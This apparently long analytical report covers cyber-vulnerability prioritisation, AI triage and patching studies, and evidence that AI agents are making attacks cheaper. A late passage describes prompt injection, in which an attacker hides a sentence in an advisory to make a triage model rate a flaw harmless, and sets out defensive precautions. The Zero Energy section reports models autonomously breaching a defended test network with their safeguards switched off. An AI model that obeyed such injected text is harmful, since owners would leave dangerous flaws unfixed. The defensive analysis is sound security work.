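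Others would start with the organisations least able to protect themselves. President Trump's order leans this way when it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The security analyst Wendy Nather has long argued that many organisations fall below a "security poverty line", where they can't afford basic defences. Ethicists who would treat the sickest patient first reason similarly, and both approaches face the objection that a state can spend a great deal on a few hard cases.

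Another approach is to prioritise the fixes that each repair the most systems. The Linux Foundation's programmes for maintainers are based on this principle, as is Moussouris's idea of a clearinghouse that routes each fix to everyone affected. The approach works only to the extent that owners install the fixes maintainers release.

Equal treatment means the same rule or the same chance for everyone. CISA treats people equally when it lets anybody download its free security tools, and it treats civilian agencies equally when it gives them all the same patch deadlines. Equal treatment is easy to provide with things that people can copy without limit, but time that assessors spend helping one organization is time they can't spend helping another.

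### Ten teams to share out

Suppose a government has ten assessor teams for a year and three candidates for their help: a large grid operator that supplies nine million people, a group of 200 small water utilities that each serve 5,000 people, and an open-source library that volunteers maintain and 10,000 organisations use. The estimates that follow are invented.

At the grid operator, the first two teams would each avert $7.5 million of expected harm, because they would deal with the worst problems. The next three would avert about $1.7 million each, and any additional teams would avert only $300,000 each. The library can use two teams, which would avert $4 million each after allowing for owners who never install the fixes. One team can assess 20 water utilities in a year and avert $20,000 at each, or $400,000 in all.

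| Principle | Grid operator | Water utilities | Library | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest consequence | 10 teams | 0 | 0 | $21.5 million |
| Least able to protect themselves | 0 | 10 | 0 | $4 million |
| Most systems cured per fix | 0 | 8 | 2 | $11.2 million |
| Equal time for each organisation | 0.05 | 9.9 | 0.05 | $4.5 million |
| Most harm averted per team | 5 | 3 | 2 | $29.2 million |

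The bottom row applies the ranking rule for systems, with a team's time as the scarce resource. It has the highest total because the last column measures what the rule maximises. Someone who believes a small town's claim to safe water shouldn't depend on how much money an attack would cost can reject that column, and no calculation can prove them wrong.

Two of the principles give different results depending on how the government applies them. Equal time for each organisation gives the utilities nearly all the teams, but equal time for each person served would give the grid operator nine, because it has nine times as many customers as all the utilities together. The library's volunteers may have even less money than the utilities, and if the government counts them among the least able, it sends two teams to the library and eight to the utilities. Curing the most systems per fix leads to the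 same split, which averts nearly three times as much harm as sending every team to the utilities.

The estimates matter most for the middle of the ranking. If an attack on a utility would do five times as much harm as assumed, each team sent there would avert $2 million in harm, and the three extra teams at the grid operator should move to the utilities. The library keeps its two teams under both estimates.

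The best division of teams depends just as much on what the grid operator would do without help. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that it would hire private assessors and do all the same work. The state's first two teams then avert $1.5 million each instead of $7.5 million, and the next three avert only about $330,000 each, less than they would at the utilities. The best division is then two teams for the grid operator, two for the library and six for the utilities.

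The government could also order the grid operator to pay for an independent assessment by a fixed date. That would free all of the government's teams for organisations that can't pay, so eight could go to the utilities and two to the library. The library's volunteers can't obey a deadline as the operator can, and a deadline might make some of them give up, so they need people and cash. It is therefore a mistake to use one list of deserving organisations to hand out every kind of help.

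Even eight teams would reach only 160 of the 200 utilities. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and ten teams covering 200 a year would need 250 years to visit them all. Visits are therefore mainly useful for finding out what many utilities have in common. If the teams learn that 120 of the 200 use the same remote-access gateway, they can press its supplier to change the default settings and install updates automatically, which would protect all 120 without another visit.

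## Using AI systems to rank and check the queue

An owner who gets no help from a government team has to sort the flaws in its own systems. Swiss NCSC's *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) reports that more and more organisations are using AI for this. They mostly use large language models, the same kind of model that helped create the backlog, which can read a bug report or a program and answer questions about it. These models do well at standard severity ratings and can often show that a flaw is real by triggering it. They are much weaker at predicting what attackers will do or how badly a failure would hurt a particular organisation.

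### What happened to curl

curl's maintainers have published unusually full records of the reports they receive. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities, and it eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 of them. In the early years maintainers confirmed over 15 per cent of reports. In 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent. On the blog daniel.haxx.se, Daniel Stenberg blamed unchecked AI text, known as slop, along with people who exaggerated whatever they had found.

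Stenberg tried milder measures before ending curl's bounty. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, curl made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could come back the next day with a new account. Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to send in made-up flaws. Money can't fully explain the rise, though, because similar projects that also paid, such as Ruby and Node, hadn't seen one.

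From about March, the reports curl received were detailed and much more often right, and they came in at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day. By April maintainers were confirming about 16 per cent (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, *Copilot or Culprit*, 2026). They had more reports to reject as well as more vulnerabilities to fix. At one report every two days with 5 per cent confirmed, maintainers reject about 3.3 a week. At one a day with 16 per cent confirmed, they reject 5.9 a week and have six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix.

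In September, OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, found the first flaw in nearly three years that curl rated high severity, and the maintainers brought their next release forward by two weeks to fix it. On 5 November it sent curl 45 more reports at once. According to the final verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, five were vulnerabilities, all low in severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that the scanner labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. A maintainer therefore still has to read every report to find the real vulnerabilities.

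### Confirming that a flaw is real and new

Liu and colleagues examined 120,918 bug reports sent to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Two AI models classified the reports by how the reporter had used AI and what the maintainers decided, and three people settled the cases where the models disagreed. Reports involving AI rose from 0.7 per cent of the total in 2024 to 8.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. About half of the reports involving AI were rated highly complete, compared with a third of the others, but maintainers confirmed them no more often than other reports to the same project in the same quarter.

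Reports did worse when AI had found the bug itself than when it had helped a person describe one. Maintainers confirmed a share about 11 percentage points lower and had reached no verdict on 62 per cent. Among AI-involved reports that did get a verdict, the valid share rose by about five points a quarter. Some of that gain may not be real, because the share without a verdict also rose, from 43 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2026, and maintainers may be leaving doubtful reports open. Some reporters also hide their use of AI, which makes the comparison less reliable.

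How people used AI mattered more than whether they used it. Where AI had helped to reproduce the fault, the odds of confirmation were 2.25 times as high. Using it to write the report made no detectable difference. The usual proof is a reproducer, a script that triggers the fault on demand, but it has to work. Maintainers rejected 23.5 per cent of AI-written reproducers and 5.1 per cent of the others. Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs of their own, after checking each claim and making sure it could be reproduced. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not decided on 14. The sample was small and the researchers are more skilled than most reporters, but the result agrees with KIberblick's experience of sending only findings that had passed a second check.

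AI agents can also try to build the proof themselves. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel. On 42 flaws that postdated the model's training data, the agents succeeded with 19 or 22, depending on the model's settings. They did worse on faults that depend on precise timing. A successful reproduction is strong evidence that a flaw is real, but a failed one is little evidence that it isn't. A maintainer who closed every report that an agent couldn't reproduce would throw out about half the genuine flaws of this type.

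Duplicates are easier to identify. *TianoForge* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on bug reports for TianoCore, an open-source project for the firmware that starts a computer. Every pair of reports that Claude marked as duplicates was a true match, and GPT-5.5 chose the right person to handle a bug 97 per cent of the time. Only one configuration caught any invalid reports, and it caught a quarter of them. An owner could reasonably let a model merge duplicates, but shouldn't let it close reports as invalid.

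*When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a 2026 pilot in which Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre used AI both to find weaknesses and to check the findings. Teams from nine public bodies scanned their own published code for a month and found 407 weaknesses. One team passed each code repository through six AI agents in turn, each of which had to challenge the previous agent's work. A person then checked every line before passing a finding on. The model fees came to £13,000, or about £32 a finding, excluding staff time. The government did not publish how many false alarms staff removed, so the pilot shows that the arrangement can work at this scale but not how much the agents contributed.

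### Labelling severity and answering the SSVC questions

Since NIST stopped scoring every flaw, someone else has to supply the missing CVSS ratings, and models can do much of this from the written description. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found the best results in this area, where the model picks from a short list of permitted answers. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) used a CVSS calculator that reproduced the official score for all 86,870 flaws in its data, so any error in a predicted score came from a wrong answer to one of the eight questions that determine the score.

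Small specialised models have scored vulnerabilities more accurately than large general ones. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares earlier experiments. GPT-4o, given 24 worked examples, missed the official score by 0.61 points on average, and models trained on many labelled flaws came closer. A hybrid, in which GPT-3.5 tidied the description and a much smaller model chose the ratings, was off by only 0.17. Current models may well do better than these older ones. An average error of 0.6 matters because so many flaws share a score of 9.8 that a small error can move one past hundreds of others.

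*From Description to Score* (2025) tests models on more than 31,000 flaws by treating the published ratings as correct, but professional analysts often disagree about those ratings. A model that matched the database perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes. And because CVSS is a weak guide to which flaws will be attacked, an owner who fills in the missing scores still learns little about what to fix first.

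The SSVC questions are closer to the decision an owner has to make. In *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues asked four models to answer them for 384 flaws, using twelve prompt styles and three runs each, for a total of 165,888 queries. For three questions, they took CISA's published labels as the truth. CISA can't label the fourth, which covers the effect on an organisation's mission and people's well-being, so they invented a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre to represent high, medium and low stakes. The best results appear below as F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that were right with the share of true cases it caught. A perfect score is 1.

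| Question | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Have attackers exploited it? | 0.79 |
| Can they automate the attack? | 0.66 |
| Partial or total control? | 0.65 |
| Effect on mission and well-being | 0.43 |

The researchers then fed each model's answers into the SSVC table to get a decision. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only model to get more decisions right than wrong, with about 22,200 correct out of some 41,500. It overrated the urgency of another 11,900 cases. The other three models overrated urgency more often than they decided correctly. After correcting for chance, all four showed at most slight agreement with CISA's exact decisions, though DeepSeek's model reached fair agreement when near misses earned partial credit. All four were cheap models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what a model of late 2026 can do.

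The study's design has lasted better than its results. The model answered separate questions, and a fixed table turned the answers into an action, so an analyst could see which answer had caused a bad decision. But a model that answers each of three questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all three right for only 73 per cent of flaws. Agencies might be tempted to use such a model where CISA's labels are missing. A wrong answer about whether an attack can be automated matters most on exposed machines, so a person should check the answers for those machines first.

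### Forecasting attacks

EPSS is hard to beat because it learns from records of real attacks, while a language model mostly learns from text about them. In their review, Ullah and colleagues rate language models as competitive with EPSS but not clearly better. Few of the studies checked whether a predicted 10 per cent chance came true one time in ten, which an owner needs to know before using the figure in the ranking rule. Results also changed with the period tested. In one study a model did better on flaws published after its training data ended than on older ones, the opposite of what would be expected if it had memorised the answers.

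*CyLens* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which language models estimated past and future EPSS scores for the same flaws and were slightly more accurate on the past scores. One flaw's score jumped from 0.31 to 55.37 per cent on 15 February 2025, and no model predicted this without information about real-world events. The jump came from new attacks, which a description written months earlier couldn't include. This suggests using a language model to read security news and vendors' bulletins every day and alert staff when a flaw they have deferred appears in a report of an attack, while EPSS continues to supply the probability of exploitation.

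### Reachability and what the owner stands to lose

A software producer doesn't know how its customers use its software. Stenberg explains in daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute* (2026) that the curl project therefore grades flaws purely from its own point of view, and that affected users may rate them differently. For example, an attacker can use the serious curl flaw from September only if the victim's program uploads a file of about 135 kilobytes over a particular version of the web protocol to a server that the attacker controls. Even then, the most likely result is a crash. A company whose programs only download from its own servers can leave the flaw for its normal update, whatever its rating.

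Judging a flaw's risk on a particular system means reading the company's code and settings, which a model can do much faster than a person. In the British pilot, models followed flaws from one service into another, which the government says traditional scanners can't do. One team's agent lowered the rating of a finding after discovering a backup mechanism, though a team member still confirmed by hand whether each system was exposed. There is little measured evidence on how often models misjudge whether an attacker can reach a flaw in a live network. Ullah and colleagues point out that developers train most models to judge a flaw in general, which is a different task from judging it on a particular machine.

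Another approach is to try to exploit each flaw. *FORGE* describes a team of AI agents that does this for about $1.50 a flaw. At that price, testing all 100,222 CVEs that VulnCheck had counted by mid-November would cost about $150,000. The agents succeeded about as often on flaws with low EPSS scores as on flaws with high ones, so EPSS seems to measure whether attackers bother with a flaw rather than whether an exploit is possible. For an owner, the test has the same weakness as CVSS, because an exploit that works in a test application may have no route to the owner's machine.

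Al Haddad and colleagues got their worst results on mission and well-being, which staff know best, so an owner doesn't need to ask a model about it. Suppose the invented hospital has 10,000 findings on 200 systems. Its managers can estimate the loss from each system's failure once, making 200 judgements, and ordinary software can then attach each estimate to every finding on that system. The model answers the questions about the flaw, and the ranking rule combines those answers with the loss estimates.

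The resulting list shows what the hospital values and where it is weak, so it would help an attacker who stole it. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, Britain's NCSC warned organisations in May 2026 that before using AI to find flaws, they should consider what information might leak, how long a provider keeps their data, which country's laws apply to it, and what the model has permission to do. The hospital can send a supplier's model only the public description of each flaw and keep the asset list and the final calculation on its own machines. Running a small model locally avoids sending anything to a supplier, and small models are good enough for severity labels.

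### One urgent flaw in a hundred

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 flaws, of which 100 are urgent, the same 1 per cent share that CISA found in its three-day tier. Suppose also that a model flags 90 per cent of the urgent flaws (its sensitivity) and passes over 95 per cent of the others (its specificity).

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
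| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Most of the model's alarms are false, even though it catches 90 per cent of urgent flaws and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the rest. Only 100 of the 10,000 flaws are urgent, so it raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, an overtriage rate of 85 per cent. If 1,000 of the flaws were urgent, the same model would raise 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, and two thirds of its alarms would be right.

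Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to check a flaw and always reaches the right answer. Checking all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours. Checking only the 585 flagged flaws would take 146 hours, still enough to occupy six people for all of a three-day deadline. If the organisation skipped the check and patched all 585 at 52 fixes a day, the rate of the typical team in the federal example, it would need more than 11 days.

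A second model can either reduce the checking or catch more of the urgent flaws, depending on how the organisation combines the two models' results. The figures below assume that both models are equally accurate and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Flaws for staff to check | Staff hours | Urgent flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read everything | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| One model | 585 | 146 | 10 |
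| Two models, staff check if either flags | 1,064 | 266 | 1 |
| Two models, staff check only if both flag | 106 | 26 | 19 |

Requiring both models to agree saves 120 hours compared with using one model but misses nine additional urgent flaws, a saving of about 13 hours per flaw. Few owners of a hospital network would accept that trade. Checking whatever either model flags takes 120 more hours than using one model and finds nine additional urgent flaws, which is well worth the time if each would otherwise create even a small chance of a serious intrusion. Matching the whole list against the KEV catalogue first takes much less time. If four of the ten missed flaws are in it, ordinary software will find them in seconds.

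Raising the model's specificity to 99 per cent would save the most labour, cutting false alarms from 495 to 99 and checking time from 146 hours to 47. Raising sensitivity from 90 to 99 per cent instead would catch nine more urgent flaws but wouldn't reduce the work. The older models that Al Haddad and colleagues tested fell far short of both figures. Even the best one rated about 29 per cent of its cases as more urgent than they were, though some by only one step.

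### Writing and testing patches

A good patch shortens the queue, which ranking alone cannot do. The best-known test of AI patching is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws. In the August 2025 final, seven teams ran their systems on 54 million lines of real open-source code containing planted flaws, and could not intervene once the systems had started.

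DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reported that the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, averaging 45 minutes per patch. DARPA's results page gives higher rates of 86 per cent found and 68 per cent patched, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. These rates match the same counts if the organisers later reduced the number of planted flaws to 63. Each successful task cost about $152.

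The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. This was a serious gap because the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and curl are written in C, though six cases are too few to measure its size. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the maintainers of one of those C programs found and fixed the flaw themselves at about the same time.

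The contest organisers checked the patches by hand after the final. A patch can stop the demonstration attack and pass every existing test while breaking something else or leaving a second route open. Such patches did not count, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a repair system for the contest. Maintainers have to make the same check. A model can also look better than it is when it works on familiar code. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on repairing Linux kernel crashes. Its patches were more often nearly identical to the developers' own when the crash dated from before the model's training data ended, possibly because it had already seen some of those fixes.

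After the contest, all seven teams published their systems, but each was tied to its own team's infrastructure, and more than six months later outsiders could hardly use them. The OSS-CRS project gives the systems a common framework so that people can combine the best parts. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took on the project in April 2026 (Diecks, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, 2026). By February 2026, the systems had already found bugs in the Linux kernel and the printing software CUPS, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

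General-purpose models now commonly write patches. In the November batch of reports for curl, some of Anthropic's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix. In the one finding that was completely wrong, the suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them.

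The maintainer in the earlier example needs 20 weeks to handle 40 flaws, at two hours of reading and three of fixing each. If a suggested patch cuts the fixing to one hour, the work takes 12 weeks. Even if every patch were perfect and the maintainer could install it unread, reading the reports would still take eight weeks. Stenberg complains that AI reports are excessively long whatever they describe, and asks for a short first paragraph written by a person, plus a working reproducer. If such reports halved this maintainer's reading time, they would save four weeks, half as much as the suggested patches, with very little effort from the sender.

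### Ways the ranking fails, and what helps

**Invented facts.** Language models can present false statements as fact, which the NCSC lists among their serious flaws. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that developers fix many vulnerabilities without recording them publicly, so a model can present an old, repaired flaw as new and no record will contradict it. Running a reproducer on the current version shows whether the flaw is still there, and the results from Liu and colleagues support requiring one with each report. A label such as "automatable" can't be tested this way, so the model should quote the sentence in the advisory that supports it, so that a checker can find it, and should be allowed to answer "unknown". Ullah and colleagues found that giving models such evidence made their answers more consistent but did not stop them from inventing facts.

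If thousands of hospitals use one model and it underrates a flaw, they all leave it unfixed, and an attacker who notices can exploit it everywhere. Adding a second model helps less than it seems to, because different models can make the same errors. The four models in the SSVC study came from four companies, but all erred mostly towards too much urgency, so a vote would have kept the bias. In the example of the 10,000 flaws, if the second model repeats half of the first one's false alarms, requiring both to agree leaves about 260 false alarms instead of 25, and checking takes about 85 hours instead of 26. Owners need a second source that works differently. One British team ran conventional scanners first and had the models investigate what the scanners flagged, and any owner can make it a rule that a KEV listing overrides the model. The evidence for these combinations is indirect, since the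 British pilot published no comparison with models working alone.

A model that ranks vulnerabilities reads its instructions along with bug reports, code comments and web pages written by strangers. An attacker could hide a sentence in an advisory telling the model to rate the flaw as harmless, a trick called prompt injection. The British teams found the same mistake of trusting a stranger's text in a repository behind a major government service, though no AI was involved. An outsider could post a specially written comment, which an automated process would pick up and run as a program on the government's machine.

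Sensible precautions limit what a manipulated model can do. It should choose from fixed answers and have no passwords or ability to change anything, and the final decision should come from a table it can't edit. Outside text should be able to raise a flaw's priority but never lower it without a person's approval. Attackers could still waste staff time with false alarms, but that does less harm than lowering a flaw's priority. Al Haddad and colleagues also recommend checking where data came from and looking for signs of tampering, since someone could plant false entries in the public databases. They assumed their own data were clean and did not test these checks.

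Stale asset data can produce wrong deadlines even when the model is perfect. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 findings are on machines that the inventory lists as internal, and 2 per cent of those findings are actually on exposed machines. Those 160 findings will get deadlines that are too long. The NCSC treats good records of what an organisation owns as a foundation, and recommends starting any AI search with the systems that outsiders can reach. An owner can scan its own addresses from the internet every week and compare the results with the inventory. When a machine's status is unknown, assuming it is exposed, as the federal rule does, is a good default.

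**Staff who stop checking.** A person who has read 50 false alarms in a row is likely to skim the next one, and 85 per cent of the alarms in the example are false. Some researchers hope that a written explanation from the model will keep reviewers alert, but none of the 23 studies in the review by Ullah and colleagues tested this on human analysts. A good explanation could also persuade a tired reviewer to accept a wrong answer. One British team had a person check every line in a pilot that produced 407 findings. That would not be possible with 10,000.

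A manager can measure how often staff wrongly dismiss urgent flaws by slipping 20 known ones into the pile they review, just as DARPA planted flaws to test machines. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses one urgent flaw in five will dismiss four of the 20 on average, and has about a 1 per cent chance of catching them all. The test takes five hours of staff time. The manager should also have someone read a random sample of what the model did not flag, although with only ten urgent flaws among 9,415, a sample of 500 would usually contain one or none. Such a sample can reveal that the model has started to miss many urgent flaws, but it won't find the last ten.

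The NCSC's most basic caution is that finding more flaws can leave an organisation worse off if it has no process for managing and fixing them. In 2025 there were about 400 newly exploited flaws, and only around 40 that attackers had used before a fix existed. An organisation that still has some of the 400 on its machines will gain more from patching them than from any search for new ones, and it can find these known flaws without AI.

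## When exploitation becomes cheap as well

Deferring most of a backlog is reasonable only while exploits are hard enough to build that attackers use few flaws. A reliable exploit could take a specialist weeks to build, and attackers who had a few that worked saw little reason to build more. AI tools are reducing that work. If they reduce it enough, a flaw that nobody has attacked may be no safer than one already attacked, and attackers may start on the 60 per cent of findings that US agencies can leave until the next upgrade.

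### How few flaws attackers use

In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), Patrick Garrity reports that the firm added 495 vulnerabilities to its own list of exploited flaws between January and June, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months. The number of new CVEs grew by 45 per cent over the same period, so the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell to 1.4 per cent. The ratio had peaked at 2.7 per cent in late 2023.

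Garrity also checked whether attackers favour flaws that AI has found. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI tools, or 1.3 per cent, almost the same rate. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), Garrity argues that the strongest models currently help defenders more than attackers.

Fourteen cases is a small number, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. Many of the 1,061 flaws were only months old, so attackers may still exploit them. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI doesn't apply for a CVE number, so the sample consists almost entirely of flaws that defenders found.

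The 1.4 per cent figure isn't the chance that attackers will use a newly published flaw, because some attacks come long after publication. Three in ten of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack. When the number of published flaws grows quickly, this delay lowers the ratio even if each flaw's eventual chance of exploitation stays the same. Dividing the 495 by the previous half-year's CVEs gives 2.0 per cent.

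Google's threat analysts use a stricter count. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 flaws that became public and came under attack between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The 2025 figure is 0.26 per cent of that year's CVEs, and the 2026 figure is about 0.21 per cent of the 67,000 published by late September. Even the 3.8 per cent that the EPSS sensors record in a month, which includes failed attempts, is low. Neither VulnCheck's share nor Google's has risen.

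The number of exploited flaws has risen, though, and an owner's urgent work depends on that number. By Google's count, it rose about 70 per cent, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. The even faster growth in harmless flaws does not help an owner whose staff could barely keep up with urgent fixes in 2025.

### What nobody sees

An attack enters these counts only if somebody notices it, works out which flaw the attacker used and publishes the finding. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were each first to report at least one exploited flaw, according to VulnCheck. Patchstack, which protects websites built on WordPress, was first for 70 flaws and CISA for 19. A third of the 495 flaws were in software for managing websites. Attackers often target such software, but specialist firms also watch it unusually closely, so that third probably overstates its share of all attacks.

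VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable machines on the internet as decoys. These decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61 in its KEV catalogue. An owner who relied on the catalogue alone would have missed the other 49.

Quieter attacks are harder to count. Most routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 that had held for four years. They think their count of 14 on these edge devices is too low, and they suspect that attackers have become better at hiding.

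In one of their cases, criminals were exploiting a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite by 9 August 2025, with suspicious activity as early as 10 July. Google began tracking the campaign only in late September, when the attackers emailed executives to demand money. Spies would not have sent that email, and might have gone unnoticed for longer. The published shares of exploited flaws are therefore minimums. If defenders notice only half of the exploited flaws, VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent should be 2.8, and the flaws they miss are likely to be on the gateways that most need protection.

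### How soon attacks follow publication

VulnCheck found that the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The firm's breakdown by age suggests that attacks sped up less than this drop implies. In both periods, about 38 per cent of the exploited flaws had come under attack within a month of publication. The median fell mainly because a smaller share of the flaws were more than two years old.

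The share of exploited flaws that were first attacked on or before the day their CVE was published also shows no steady trend. It rose from 23.6 per cent in 2024 to 29 per cent in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, and was 23.4 per cent in early 2026. Garrity warned the magazine that a CVE's publication date is an imperfect starting point, since some flaws become public earlier in other ways.

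The same breakdown gives a rough idea of what faster patching can achieve:

| First evidence of attack | Flaws | Share | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 116 | 23% | Less exposure, and checks for intruders |
| Within the next month | 75 | 15% | Patching in days |
| Later | 304 | 61% | Ordinary patching |

The median of 43 days that Verizon reports for patching a KEV flaw is too slow for the 75 flaws in the middle row. A three-day deadline therefore makes most of its difference on those 75, about one exploited flaw in seven. It would have come too late for the 116 in the top row, even if staff always met it.

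The middle row may grow. Google attributes most of this year's increase in exploited flaws to quick attacks on flaws that already had a patch. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11, and that 22 of this year's came in August. Without August, the average would be between nine and ten. Subtracting zero-days from Google's totals leaves the exploited flaws that had patches, which rose from two or three a month to about seven.

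Google suspects that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published exploit code. Its best example is a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which defenders at a company called Hacktron AI found with an AI agent. In February, CISA listed the flaw as exploited. One group attacked it within four days of disclosure, and five more had done so by the seventh day.

Google also found that half of the flaws it judged to be AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. It thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at important software. The number of flaws Google rated high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but these were still only 3 per cent of disclosures (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Because so few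 flaws are rated high-risk, defenders can still use the rating to help decide what to fix first.

### Attackers with AI tools

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. Several criminal groups planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google told the software's maker and may have stopped the attack. Google's analysts had high confidence that AI was involved because the code resembled a textbook and included an invented CVSS score. The exploit worked only for somebody who already had a valid password, which limited the danger. The same report describes a North Korean group sending thousands of prompts to an AI model to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

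By the autumn, officials in Britain had seen little effect on the number of attacks. On 22 September The Record reported that software makers had issued record numbers of patches without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026)). On 3 November the head of the NCSC predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents, though experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase in step with discovery (Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026)).

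Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents worked fast, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, because attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models. The agents exploited nothing new and were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, although the NCSC warned that later versions might be quieter. It said standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

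This pattern could hurt many organisations without changing the exploited share at all. If cheap agents attack ten times as many victims through the same few hundred flaws, VulnCheck's ratio stays the same, but each owner is more likely to be attacked. Ranking still works in that case because the dangerous flaws are already on the lists, but owners have much less time to fix them. Some weaknesses are not on any list. The NCSC mentions forgotten access keys, which agents can now find in minutes and which no patch queue will contain.

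### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the strongest evidence so far that skilled attacks are becoming cheap. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the NCSC had reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, which contained a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy followed many recommended defences and had no deliberately planted way in.

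OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

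Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore concludes that the result doesn't mean anyone with the public version could break into a real company. Even so, strong defences are no longer enough against these models if no one is watching them.

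Results from a test on real software are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39 per cent success rate on hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any at the top level. GPT-6 Astra still fails more often than not at finding and exploiting new weaknesses in real products.

The price of a break-in affects which victims are worth attacking. If a skilled team spends $20,000 on each attempt and succeeds one time in four, a break-in costs it $80,000, and it will leave most small organisations alone. An attacker who pays $168 per attempt and succeeds one time in 50 spends $8,400 per break-in. At that price, it would be worth attacking some of the systems that owners put off fixing because they expect nobody to bother with them.

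Criminals don't yet have these models without safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, a gap that was previously six to ten months. Users can easily remove downloadable models' safeguards. If the current gap held, these models would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

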